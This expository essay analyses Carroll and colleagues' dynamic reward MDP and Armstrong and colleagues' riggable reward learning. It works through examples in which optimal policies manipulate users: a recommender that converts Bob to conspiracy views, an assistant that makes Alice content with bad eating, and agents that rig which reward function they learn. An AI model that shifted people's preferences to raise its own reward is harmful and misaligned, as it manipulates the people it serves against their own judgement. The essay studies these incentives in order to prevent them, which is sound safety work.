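# Treating a changeable reward function as part of the state: what the reduction to an ordinary Markov decision process settles and what it leaves open

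## The problem: a reward function that changes while the system acts

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by collecting reward, and a reward function is the rule that scores each outcome. When the program serves a person, the reward function stands in for what that person wants. Engineers estimate it from clicks, ratings or comparisons between answers, then train the program to score well on the estimate. The usual method assumes that the person's preferences stay the same. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that current approaches treat personalization as a static task, although a user's preferences may change. A program that chooses what someone reads, or talks with them every evening, can also help cause those changes.

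*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of sequential choice to cover such cases. The extension is small and easiest to see by comparison with the ordinary model.

### One fixed reward function

The ordinary model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, a transition function T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives the points for that transition. The word "Markov" marks a restriction: the probabilities for the next state depend on the present state and action alone, however the process got there. A policy, written π, says which action to take in each state, and it may take into account how many steps remain. With a finite horizon of H steps, the task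 is to find a policy that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible:

E_π [ R(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H) ]

Here E_π stands for the average over all the runs that could happen when π picks the actions.

An office coffee machine is either clean or clogged. Brewing with a clean machine earns 3 points and clogs it half the time. Brewing with a clogged machine earns nothing and leaves it clogged. Descaling loses 1 point and always leaves the machine clean. Over three steps from a clean start, always brewing earns 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 = 5.25 points on average. The best policy, found by working backwards from the last step, earns 6.25 on average. It descales a clogged machine at the second step but not at the third, because no brewing follows. Brewing with a clean machine earns 3 points at every step, so we don't have to decide whose valuation of the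 coffee to use when comparing policies.

### Why a person's reward function can move

A person's reward function can't be observed directly, so the term needs a practical definition. Carroll and colleagues propose applying the best available technique for learning rewards to the person today and recording how he would now evaluate every possible transition. The result is his reward function under his present cognitive state, which they write θ (theta), also called the reward parameter. Applying the same technique later may give different values. Their extreme case is two measurements of one person eighty years apart.

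Under this definition, θ covers more than preferences in the everyday sense. It includes anything inside the person that affects his evaluation, such as beliefs, moods and hunger, because existing techniques do not separate these from preferences. A click on clickbait is recorded as a liking for clickbait, and a weak chess player's blunders can look like a wish to lose. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a change of belief should be called a reward change, or that a man who has just eaten breakfast and doesn't want another has changed his tastes. They still leave the boundary open, so θ includes whatever the learning technique fails to separate from preference. They are also sceptical that one could instead find a single true reward function that never changes, because this would require either a correct model of every human bias or feedback from a person who has none.

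Two measurements of a person's preferences may also differ because of the measurement process itself. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answered questions on which they held no opinion, and answered differently the next time. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on human ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "annotator drift", labels that change over time, among the common errors in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to counter it. Under Carroll and colleagues' definition, the same drift could count as a change in θ. Their model cannot be used to determine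 whether the drift is an error or a change in θ, because it takes the reward functions as given.

Some preference change happens whether or not an AI system is present. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, collect evidence for this from psychology and economics. Adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, while older people give more to close relationships. Hunger alters impatience, and people who have chosen one of two options often come to like it better afterwards. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026), in *HorizonBench*, measured the effect of life events by following 160 people for 13 weeks. Participants named an experience they had planned for the next two weeks, listed six preferences it might affect, and rated them on a seven-point scale before the event and again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events with complete ratings, between two and five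 of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since the figure only compares ratings before and after. Participants had also picked preferences they thought likely to shift. Still, a three-point move on a seven-point scale is large enough to reverse what an assistant should do.

Experimental evidence suggests that a system can change people's preferences. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with a human or a chatbot, then randomly assigned them a partner for a five-minute text conversation. Talking to the chatbot made people more willing to choose one next time, including those who had asked for a human. In a separate 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 participants held short daily conversations with an AI, and their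 preferences moved toward AI and away from humans, though only when the conversations turned personal. These are stated preferences about future conversations, which are weaker evidence than a record of whom people later turned to. But they are preferences about the system itself, which matter most to a program whose reward depends on people wanting to use it.

Exposure can also weaken a preference. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), chatbots that sought a relationship with the user started with an 11-point advantage in how engaging people found them, then lost appeal over the month. Ratings from early conversations, which developers typically use for training, therefore overestimated how much people would approve later. An engineer who fits a reward function in the first week gets a different one from an engineer who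 fits it in the fourth, even if neither makes a mistake.

### The dynamic reward MDP

Carroll and colleagues formalize this as a Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), a tuple (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). S and A are the states and actions, as before. Θ is the set of reward parameters that the person could come to have, and they assume that for each one, some policy brings it about with positive probability. The transition function is T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), so an action can change the person's reward parameters as well as the state of the world. A family of reward functions, one R_θ for each θ in Θ, replaces the single R.

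Any reward function in the family can score any transition, including one that takes place while the person holds a different θ. For example, a sober man can have firm views about what others should do for him when he is drunk. The DR-MDP definition lets those views be expressed as rewards, but does not specify whether to evaluate actions by them or by the views he holds while drunk. Li and colleagues use similar notation in an engineering benchmark, where a user's reward for a response depends on his current state, which life events can alter. They evaluate responses by the user's current state because they want to test whether an assistant keeps up with changes in its user.

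Carroll and colleagues separate the system's influence from change that would have happened anyway. Suppose the system has a "do nothing" action, and call the policy that always takes it the inaction policy. Under that policy, the person's reward parameters follow some probability distribution over sequences (θ_0, θ_1, …, θ_{H−1}), called the natural reward evolution. A policy influences the reward if it produces a different distribution. Tastes can therefore drift without any influence from the system, and a system that keeps someone's tastes fixed when they would otherwise have changed has influenced them. The weak point of this definition is its baseline, because a system such as a news feed has to show something. Carroll and colleagues admit that what they count as doing nothing in their own clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary.

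A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) over the H steps, with θ held fixed even at steps where the person holds a different one. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ. A change in the reward function does not by itself produce ambiguity. For example, if a person's enthusiasm for jazz doubles, the reward for playing him jazz doubles too, but if jazz is the only thing at stake, the same policy remains optimal.

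### Bob and the conspiracy content

Carroll and colleagues' smallest example has one person, Bob, and only one external state, so the notation can omit that state. At each step, a recommender system either does nothing or shows Bob conspiracy content, an action called "influence". Bob has two possible reward parameters, natural (N) and influenced (I), and he starts at N. His next parameter depends only on the system's action. Influence makes him a conspiracy theorist (I) by the next step, and doing nothing keeps him at N or returns him there, so the system has to keep influencing him to hold him at I.

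| Action | Bob's next reward parameter | Points under R_N | Points under R_I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | N | 10 | −100 |
| Influence | I | −100 | 100 |

The values of −100 and 100 for influence appear in Carroll and colleagues' discussion of Bob. All four values appear in their second story, about an AI trainer that nudges a tired woman to exercise, which they describe as mathematically identical to Bob's. The researchers did not measure these numbers but chose them as plausible answers from someone asked, in each frame of mind, to put a value on every transition. Natural Bob despises conspiracy theories and would not want to be shown them even if he came to believe them, while influenced Bob would always want them, even if he stopped believing.

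Suppose the system influences Bob at k of the H steps. The total reward under R_N is 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, which is largest when k = 0. Under R_I it is −100(H − k) + 100k = 200k − 100H, which is largest when k = H. Over three steps, never influencing Bob scores 30 under R_N and −300 under R_I, while always influencing him scores −300 under R_N and 300 under R_I. Influencing him once scores −80 under R_N and −100 under R_I. Randomising does not help, because k then becomes the expected number of influence steps, which still cannot be both 0 and H. So no policy is best for both reward functions, and Bob's DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous.

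The proof requires only that R_N rank doing nothing above influence and that R_I rank influence above doing nothing. The sizes of the numbers in the table don't affect it. They matter once points from R_N are added to points from R_I, because adding them assumes that a point means the same to Bob under either reward function.

### Two claims to test

To a reader who knows the standard theory, the difficulty may seem to be only a matter of bookkeeping, because the state can include Bob's reward parameter and a single fixed reward function can then depend on it. Carroll and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that once someone has chosen a rule that assigns a utility to every full trajectory, there is always an ordinary MDP with exactly the same optimal policies. This is the first claim, that a problem with a changing reward function reduces to an ordinary MDP. The reduction would be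 much less useful in practice if the state had to hold far more than Bob's current reward parameter, or things that no designer can observe.

The second claim, from Carroll and colleagues, is that moving θ into the state does not answer their original question of which of Bob's reward functions should score each step. It could be the one he had, the one he has, the one he will have, or one he merely could have had. Kanwal and Tran likewise find alignment underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's evolving preferences count. If they are right, the remaining question is one of value, and no amount of computing power will settle it. They would be wrong if the transition probabilities and rewards were enough to determine which reward function should score each step.

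## Putting the current reward function into the state

Suppose an engineer models Bob using only his single external state and leaves out his reward parameter, θ. Showing him conspiracy content then earns −100 points one time and 100 another, even though the state and action are the same. An ordinary MDP does not allow this, because its reward must depend only on the transition. The usual remedy is to add the missing variable, here θ, to the state.

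### The construction

Start from a DR-MDP (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ). A state of the new problem is a pair (s, θ), made up of the state of the world and the reward parameter the person holds at that moment. The actions stay as they were. The new transition function T′ gives the same probabilities as the old one:

T′((s′, θ′) | (s, θ), a) = T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The new reward function takes θ from the present pair and applies the matching member of the old family:

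R′((s, θ), a, (s′, θ′)) = R_θ(s, a, s′)

The new problem is Markov because T already gave the probabilities of s′ and θ′ from s, θ and a alone, so the earlier part of a run does not help to predict the next pair. The reward is fixed because R′ is a single function that applies at every step. For Bob, the four entries of R′ are the points in the earlier table, with R_N applying at N and R_I at I. R′ stays the same when his state changes during a run, just as the price of coffee stays the same when the coffee machine clogs and brings in a different amount.

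Along any run, the rewards from R′ add up to

R_{θ_0}(s_0, a_0, s_1) + R_{θ_1}(s_1, a_1, s_2) + … + R_{θ_{H−1}}(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

This sum scores each step by the θ the person holds at that step, a rule that Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Every policy produces each run with the same probability in both problems, so its expected total is the same in both, and the same policies are optimal. Other evaluation rules, such as scoring every step by the person's first θ, need a different R′. They may also need a state that stores some of the past, like the running reward total in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026).

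To solve the new problem, let V_n(s, θ) be the best expected total with n steps left, and set V_0 to zero. Then

V_n(s, θ) = max_a Σ_{s′, θ′} T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) [ R_θ(s, a, s′) + V_{n−1}(s′, θ′) ]

This is the Bellman equation, the general form of the backwards calculation for the coffee machine. The expression in square brackets combines points from different reward functions. The person scores the present step with his current θ, while V_{n−1}(s′, θ′) consists of points he will award later, when he may hold another θ.

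Many textbooks and programs use a reward function that depends on the state and action but not the next state. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of methods for inferring people's rewards from their choices, defines the MDP this way. Averaging R′ over the possible next states converts it to this form. Ma and Yu (2018) point out in *State-Augmentation Transformations for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that this averaging is harmless when the goal is the expected total reward but gives wrong values when the goal involves risk.

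Ma and Yu give the example of a shop that can hold two items. Depending on demand, an empty shop that orders two loses 8 with probability 1/4, breaks even with probability 1/2 or gains 8 with probability 1/4. Averaging the reward over demand replaces this gamble with a certain 0, which has the same mean but no risk. To preserve the risk, Ma and Yu also enlarge the state, adding the last transition and its reward, and prove that the enlarged problem reproduces the full distribution of total rewards. Bob's rewards don't depend on the next state, so averaging changes nothing for him.

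### Factored MDPs

Planning researchers used states made of several variables long before anyone applied them to changing preferences. Such a model is called a factored MDP, and Carroll and colleagues describe the pair (s, θ) as an instance of one. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, as *Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (2013) explains, so writing out the full transition table soon becomes impractical. A factored MDP replaces the table with one diagram per action, called a dynamic Bayesian network, in which arrows run from each present variable to the next-step variables that depend on it. Bob's diagrams have no arrows because only the action affects his next θ.

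Standard solution methods work through an explicit list of states. In *Stochastic Dynamic Programming with Factored Representations*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (2000) instead write the probabilities and rewards as decision trees, and do one calculation for all the states that end at the same leaf. Suppose θ records a person's opinions on music and food, and the system only chooses music. If his opinions on food affect neither his reward nor anything that changes it, such an algorithm can group all the states that differ only in those opinions.

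*Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains* (2012) states that factored transitions do not generally lead to a structured value function, so the value of a state may not split into one part for s and another for θ. When rewards depend on θ, the reward itself may not split this way. In the coffee machine example, with one step left, a clean machine is worth 3 points if the person wants coffee and 0 if he doesn't. A clogged machine is worth 0 either way. These four values can't be written as a score for the machine plus a score for the person, so a planner has to consider the two together.

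The format also assumes that the system can observe every variable. *Partitioned Linear Programming Approximations for MDPs* (2012) includes this assumption in its definition. The assumption is strong for a person's θ, since nobody observes a reward function directly.

### When a clock is enough

Sometimes a reward function changes on a known timetable that no action can alter. The state then needs only the step number t. If R_t is the reward function in force at step t, the construction is

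R′((s, t), a, (s′, t + 1)) = R_t(s, a, s′)

and t goes up by one at each step, whatever the system does.

Suppose visitors reach the office at the third step, and a cup of coffee is then worth 10 points instead of 3. We work backwards from that last step, where a clean machine is worth 10 and a clogged one is worth nothing. At the second step, brewing with a clean machine gives 3 points plus a 50% chance of the 10, or 8 on average. Descaling gives −1 plus a guaranteed 10, or 9. The best policy is to brew at the first step, descale at the second even if the machine is still clean, and brew for the visitors at the third, for a total of 12. Always brewing earns 7 on average. The best action with a clean machine differs between the first and second steps, so a policy based only on the machine's condition can't do as well.

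The system in this example prepares for a change in the reward function but can't cause, prevent or hasten it. A clock can't replace θ for Bob, because he may be at N or at I at the second step, depending on what the system did at the first. A clock also isn't enough for a mood that changes at random, even if the system has no effect on it. The best action may depend on the person's current mood, so the state has to include it.

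When the horizon is finite, the optimal action can also depend on the number of steps left, so Carroll and colleagues write their optimal policies as π(s, θ, t).

### Solving Bob's case

Each of Bob's actions has only one possible next state, so the Bellman equation reduces to comparing two numbers. Each entry below adds the immediate points to the best total from the next state.

| Steps left | At N, do nothing | At N, influence | At I, do nothing | At I, influence |
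|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **10** | −100 | −100 | **100** |
| 2 | 10 + 10 = **20** | −100 + 100 = 0 | −100 + 10 = −90 | 100 + 100 = **200** |
| 3 | 10 + 20 = 30 | −100 + 200 = **100** | −100 + 20 = −80 | 100 + 200 = **300** |
| 4 | 10 + 100 = 110 | −100 + 300 = **200** | −100 + 100 = 0 | 100 + 300 = **400** |

When Bob is already at I, influencing him is best at every horizon. When he is at N, the best action is to do nothing with one or two steps left and to influence him with three or more. Comparing total rewards from N gives the same answer. Never influencing Bob gives a total of 10H. Influencing him at every step gives −100 at the first step and 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. The second total is larger when 90H exceeds 200, which first happens at H = 3.

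These values qualify a remark by Carroll and colleagues that, for any horizon above two, the optimal policy always influences Bob, regardless of his current cognitive state. The remark is correct along the run that the optimal policy produces, where the system influences him at the first step and he stays at I until the end. But a policy also covers states that it would not normally reach. If Bob talks to a sensible friend and is back at N with two steps left, influencing him again would earn 0 in total and leaving him alone would earn 20, so the optimal policy leaves him alone. Their appendix also lists Bob's case as one where influence is optimal at every horizon, which conflicts with the first two rows of the table and with their statement that influence becomes worthwhile from the third timestep.

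The remark holds without exception if the horizon is how far ahead the system plans at each step. A news feed has no last step, and its program may plan H steps ahead, take the first action of the best plan, and then plan H steps ahead again. Carroll and colleagues call this replanning. With H = 3, there are always three steps left in the plan, so the system influences Bob whenever he is at N. In their results for the AI trainer, which has the same numbers as Bob's example, the system nudges the tired woman only if it plans more than two steps ahead.

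Under replanning, a system that looks two steps ahead never influences natural Bob, however long it runs, and earns 1,000 points over 100 steps, while a system that looks three steps ahead earns 9,800. Short foresight protects Bob less if he is already at I, because even a system that looks one step ahead will keep him there.

Discounting also removes the need to track the time step. In the infinite-horizon MDP that *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes, neither the reward nor the transition probabilities depend on the date, and each step counts for β times as much as the one before, with β between 0 and 1. Never influencing Bob is then worth 10/(1 − β), while always influencing him from N is worth −100 + 100β/(1 − β). When β is above 0.55, always influencing him is worth more, and the best policy influences him in both states at every step.

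### Bob's reward function as part of the world

The Bellman equation has the same form for influencing natural Bob as for descaling the coffee machine. Descaling a clogged machine loses 1 point and puts it in a state where brewing earns 3. Influencing natural Bob loses 100 points and puts him in a state where influence earns 100. No term in the equation marks the second change as a change to someone's standards. Once θ is in the state, a solver handles it like anything else that actions can change, and the best policy changes it whenever the points gained later make up for the points lost.

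The calculation includes natural Bob's objection as −100 points at the first step, but only once, because he no longer objects at the second. If he objected ten times as strongly, at −1000 points, influence would still have the higher total from the thirteenth step onwards. A long enough horizon outweighs any fixed penalty, as long as influenced Bob keeps awarding 100 points a step and natural Bob only 10.

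The solver has correctly found the best policy for R′, so someone who thinks the result is wrong for Bob has to object to R′ itself. R′ takes both θ and θ′ as arguments but scores each step by θ and ignores θ′, a choice Carroll and colleagues call arbitrary. Scoring each step by θ′ would make influence worth 100 and doing nothing worth 10 even with a single step left, so a system with no future to plan for would also influence Bob.

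### Long horizons

Carroll and colleagues generalize Bob's case in their Theorem 1, which covers problems with finitely many states and two reward parameters, here again called N and I. The person starts at N in state s_0, and every transition is deterministic. He moves to I only if the system takes a particular influence action in a particular reachable state, and he can't return from I to N.

The theorem compares long-run averages. Write r̄(π, s, θ) for the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns from (s, θ) as the number of steps grows without limit. Let s′_I be the state that follows the influence action, and let Π_N be the set of policies that never bring about I. Suppose that for some policy π and some positive number ε,

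r̄(π, s′_I, I) − max_{π_N ∈ Π_N} r̄(π_N, s_0, N) > ε

Then for every sufficiently long horizon, all policies that are optimal for real-time reward influence the person. If the long-run average reward per step can be higher at I than the best achievable at N, a system with enough time will move him to I.

The proof constructs a policy that takes the shortest route to the place of influence, takes the influence action, and then follows π. Getting there takes a fixed number of steps, and the policy can lose only a fixed number of points on the way. After that, it earns on average over ε more points per step than any policy that leaves the person at N, so its gain eventually exceeds the loss.

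Bob's example does not satisfy the theorem's conditions, because doing nothing returns him to N. If his conversion were permanent, every best value in the table would stay the same, since the best policy never lets him go back. The long-run averages would be 100 at I and 10 at N, so the condition would hold for any ε below 90. The theorem would then guarantee influence at some long horizon, and the table shows that three steps are enough.

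The condition concerns reward per step in the long run, and where it fails, a longer horizon can remove the incentive for influence. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 points at the third and one point less at each step after that. Influence is better for horizons of 6 to 15 steps and worse for longer ones. Clickbait follows a simpler version of this pattern, because it raises engagement at once but makes users distrust the recommendations later. A system that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait to users who still trust the feed, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues report that this was among YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

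If the two long-run averages are equal, the best choice may keep changing as the horizon grows. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which an agent that avoids influence receives almost nothing at the first step and then alternates between 2 points and 0, while an agent that exerts influence receives 1 point at every step. Influence is optimal at every odd horizon and no even one.

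## Choosing which reward function scores each step

The reward function R′ scores each step by the θ that Bob holds when the step begins, but nothing in the definition of an MDP requires this. The most general reward function on the augmented state has the form

R(s, θ, a, s′, θ′)

An engineer could score each step with the person's reward function at the start of the step, the one at the end, or a mixture of the two.

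Carroll and colleagues consider two things that someone might mean by saying that θ simply belongs in the state. The first is that the reward for each step is R_θ(s, a, s′), using the value of θ at that step. Someone who means this has adopted the real-time rule, perhaps without noticing that there are others. The second is only that the reward can depend on θ and θ′ in some way still to be decided, which leaves the rule as open as it is in the DR-MDP.

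They prefer their own notation because it keeps evaluations that R′ drops, such as a man's objection today to a future in which he is manipulated and enjoys it.

A defender of real-time reward can reply that R′ should leave them out, because the person living through a moment is the right one to judge it. That may be true, but it is a view about what is good for people, and adding a variable to the state does not support it.

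### Six rules applied to Bob

Carroll and colleagues compare eight evaluation rules. Two of them, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, restrict which policies the system may use. Five of the other six differ only in which reward function's points the system tries to maximise. Under the sixth, myopic reward, the system uses the same points as under real-time reward but plans only one step ahead.

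R_θ[t] is short for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the points that reward function R_θ gives to step t. The steps run from 0 to H − 1, and θ_H is the reward parameter the person holds after the last step. Let p_t(θ) be the probability that the person would hold θ at step t if the system did nothing throughout, and let θ* be the reward parameter the designer considers right.

| Rule | What the system maximises, on average | Never influence Bob | Always influence Bob |
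|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ_t R_{θ_t}[t] | 30 | **100** |
| Final | Σ_t R_{θ_H}[t] | 30 | **300** |
| Initial | Σ_t R_{θ_0}[t] | **30** | −300 |
| Natural-shifts | Σ_t Σ_θ p_t(θ) R_θ[t] | **30** | −300 |
| Myopic | R_{θ_t}[t], separately at each step | **10** | −100 |
| Privileged, with θ* = N | Σ_t R_N[t] | **30** | −300 |
| Privileged, with θ* = I | Σ_t R_I[t] | −300 | **300** |

Bob starts at N and the horizon is three steps. The myopic row shows only a single step at N because a myopic system compares nothing beyond that step. Mixing the two actions does not beat the better of the two policies in any row.

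Initial and natural-shifts reward agree here because Bob would stay at N if the system left him alone. Under final reward, the last action determines which reward function scores the whole run. If the system does nothing at the last step, Bob ends at N, and the best total under R_N is 30. If it influences him at the last step, he ends at I, and R_I scores all three steps, including the first, which natural Bob hated, so the best total is 300. Real-time reward favours influencing natural Bob only in runs of at least three steps, but final reward favours it even in a one-step run, by 100 points to 10.

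The transition probabilities are the same in every row, and the same solver can handle all the rules, although some require it to store more than the present θ. But the choice of rule determines whether the system leaves Bob alone or converts him at the first step and keeps him converted.

The choice of rule matters even when the system can't influence anyone. Carroll and colleagues call the reward parameter uninfluenceable if it evolves the same way under every policy. Suppose a meal service cooks for a man for three weeks. He prefers meat now but will become a vegetarian at the start of the second week, whatever the service sends him. A week of the food he prefers is worth 1 point, and a week of the other kind 0.

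Under real-time reward, the best menu is meat in the first week and vegetables in the other two. Under initial reward, it is meat for all three weeks. Under final reward, it is vegetables for all three, even though he still wants meat in the first week. Each menu earns 3 points by its own rule and fewer by the other two. The state only has to include the current week here, but someone still has to decide which reward function scores each week.

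### Real-time reward and unanimous preferences

Real-time reward can favour a policy that the person would reject under every reward function he could have. Carroll and colleagues show this in an example with two reward parameters, here called A and B. As in Bob's case, influence moves the person to B, and doing nothing moves him to A or keeps him there. Under R_A, doing nothing earns 5 points and influence earns 0. Under R_B, doing nothing earns 25 and influence earns 20.

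Both reward functions rank doing nothing above influence, so this DR-MDP is not normatively ambiguous. But suppose the person starts at A with three steps to go. Doing nothing throughout earns 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 points of real-time reward, while influencing him twice and then doing nothing earns the maximum, 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Under R_A at all three steps, that policy earns 5 points, compared with 15 for doing nothing. Under R_B at all three steps, it earns 65, compared with 75. The policy that maximizes real-time reward is therefore 10 points worse than doing nothing under either reward function.

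The extra points come from a constant bonus, because R_B is R_A plus 20 points at every step, whatever the system does. In an ordinary MDP with a fixed horizon, this bonus would not affect any decision, because every policy would receive it. Here the system receives it only while the person is at B, so moving him there raises its total.

Carroll and colleagues reject the conclusion that the system should move people to wherever they give the highest scores, because it overrides a judgement on which all of the person's reward functions agree. Their answer is convincing if the 20 points only mean that the person marks more generously at B, but less so if his life really does feel better there. Real-time reward treats both cases alike, because it assumes that points given at different times are comparable.

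### Final reward and steerable learning

The case for final reward is that people often understand an experience better in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who wants to be healthier and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and calming her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. By the end she eats badly and is content. Final Alice approves of what the assistant did, but only because it changed her standards, so her approval is weaker evidence than if she had reached it independently.

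Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse a similar problem in agents that learn their reward function while they act. They define the value of a policy π as

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R(h)

Here h is a complete history of actions and observations, and P(R | h) is the probability the learning process assigns to reward function R after that history. If each history leads to a single reward function, this is final reward, in which the function the agent has learned by the end scores everything that came before.

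In their running example, a child chooses between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child asks one parent, and the answer determines which reward function is correct. The banker's reward function is easier to satisfy and gives 10 points, while the doctor's gives 1.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the correct reward function depends only on the environment, and the history just provides evidence about which environment the agent is in. Writing μ for the environment, there must be probabilities P(R | μ) such that

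P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h)

If the child knows that the parents agree but does not know what they think, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.

A process is *unriggable* if the average of the reward functions it could end with is the same for every policy, from any point in the history. This is a weaker condition than being uninfluenceable. Suppose each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other. Whichever parent the child asks, the average is half of one reward function plus half of the other, so the process is unriggable. But it isn't uninfluenceable, because the parents may disagree, and then the answer depends on which parent the child asks. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing whom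 to ask.

In a riggable process, the agent may accept a loss that is certain. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because doing so yields 10 − 1 = 9 points and asking the father yields only 1. Yet the banker's reward function gives 10 points for asking the father and 9 for asking the mother, and the doctor's gives 1 and 0. As in the example with A and B, the best policy scores worse than the alternative under every reward function involved.

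Armstrong and colleagues prove that this danger is specific to riggable processes. If a process is unriggable, its optimal policy never does worse for certain than another policy by all the reward functions the process could learn. If it is riggable, there is always some relabelling of its reward functions that makes the optimal policy do exactly that. (The relabelling must be affine, which means that it preserves weighted averages.)

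An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns 1 point if its own colour wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to earn the point if the opposite colour wins. Each reward function still has probability one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the switch because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

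They also trained agents in a small grid world with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 points per move. In one version, both parents would have answered "doctor", and the agent learned to avoid them. Its reward function was an equal mixture of the two possible reward functions until it asked, so walking straight to the money was worth 4.9 points. The same walk was worth −0.1 points by the doctor's reward function, while fetching the stethoscope would have earned 0.9.

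Bob's case is riggable under final reward. R_I scores the run if the system always influences him, and R_N scores it if the system never does. Measuring final Bob's views more accurately would not help, because the system causes those views.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual solution. In their example, an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the function itself. It would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope if the instruction instead referred to what the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on. For Bob, the equivalent is the reward parameter he would have had at the end if the system had done nothing. That parameter is N, so the 300 points are no longer available and the best policy is to leave him alone.

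This method requires a default policy to define what would have happened. In the grid world, the default was to walk to the mother, which made her answer correct by definition. A default of walking to the father would have made his answer correct. The method stops the agent from choosing which parent's answer counts, because the designer makes that choice when setting the default. It also limits later correction, since Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable.

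### Initial reward, lock-in and the writer's curse

Initial reward scores every step with the reward function the person had before the system started, so no action can change which function does the scoring. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why the system can still have an incentive to influence the person.

One problem with scoring every step by the initial reward function is *reward lock-in*. If Bob starts at I, then R_I scores every step, and the best policy is to influence him forever. If he returns to N by chance and no longer wants to see conspiracy content, this rule gives no weight to his new preference, so the system influences him back to I. Relearning his reward function from time to time may not help, because Bob at I will ask for more conspiracy content. The name comes from discussions of "value lock-in", in which advanced AI fixes the values of a whole society. Here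 it refers to a system unnaturally keeping one person at one reward function.

Carroll and colleagues also work through a case based on Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. A person and a robot make soup, which takes three onions and one plate. Besides the score, the person gets θ points for each onion she delivers and 1 − θ for each plate, with θ between 0 and 1. Doing either job makes her like it more. Delivering an onion moves θ halfway to 1, and delivering a plate moves it halfway to 0.

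Suppose she starts at θ = 0 and cares only about plates. Under real-time reward, the robot has a reason to block the plates until she takes up onions, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so she would have more to enjoy. Under initial reward, the robot has a reason to keep her away from onions, even when she is passing them and could easily put one in a pot, because that single onion would move θ to 1/2 and she would then spend less time on plates. These predictions come from the reward functions, not from trained robots, but they show that both rules can lead a robot to obstruct the person it is helping.

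The other problem is that maximizing initial reward can move a person away from the reward function being maximized. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, which they call the writer's curse. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and value each step of it at −10.

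Under initial reward, the assistant should push Derek into poetry and keep him there, because ambitious Derek rates the poet's life highest. Living that life also changes θ. The change itself adds no reward, but it still counts as influence under Carroll and colleagues' definition, which covers side effects.

Suppose Derek, while ambitious, gives 10 points to each step of a poet's life. Ten steps are then worth 100 points under initial reward, but −100 to Derek as he lives them. If Derek the poet valued each step at −1,000 instead, the assistant's policy would be the same, because initial reward uses only the reward function he starts with. The outcome can therefore be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward. Derek's ratings of his life as he lives it would not reveal the conflict, because he is never ambitious and a poet at the same time.

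If the assistant replans at each step and treats Derek's present θ as the initial one, it pushes him into poetry while he is ambitious and stops once he is unhappy. This is time-inconsistent, since the first plan was to keep him writing. Replanning does not protect Bob at I, because his present reward function always rewards more influence.

### Natural-shifts, myopic and privileged reward

Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by allowing for changes that would have happened anyway. In the meal example, it gives the same menu as real-time reward, because the man becomes a vegetarian whatever the service does. But it doesn't help Derek, because he would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. The reward function he has when ambitious therefore scores every step, and the assistant still pushes him into poetry.

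The rule also ignores any improvement the system makes to a person's views. If a therapy chatbot helps someone see that a habit of thought is harmful, natural-shifts reward still scores the conversation by the views that person would have held without the chatbot. Carroll and colleagues consider this a serious drawback, since changing people for the better may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

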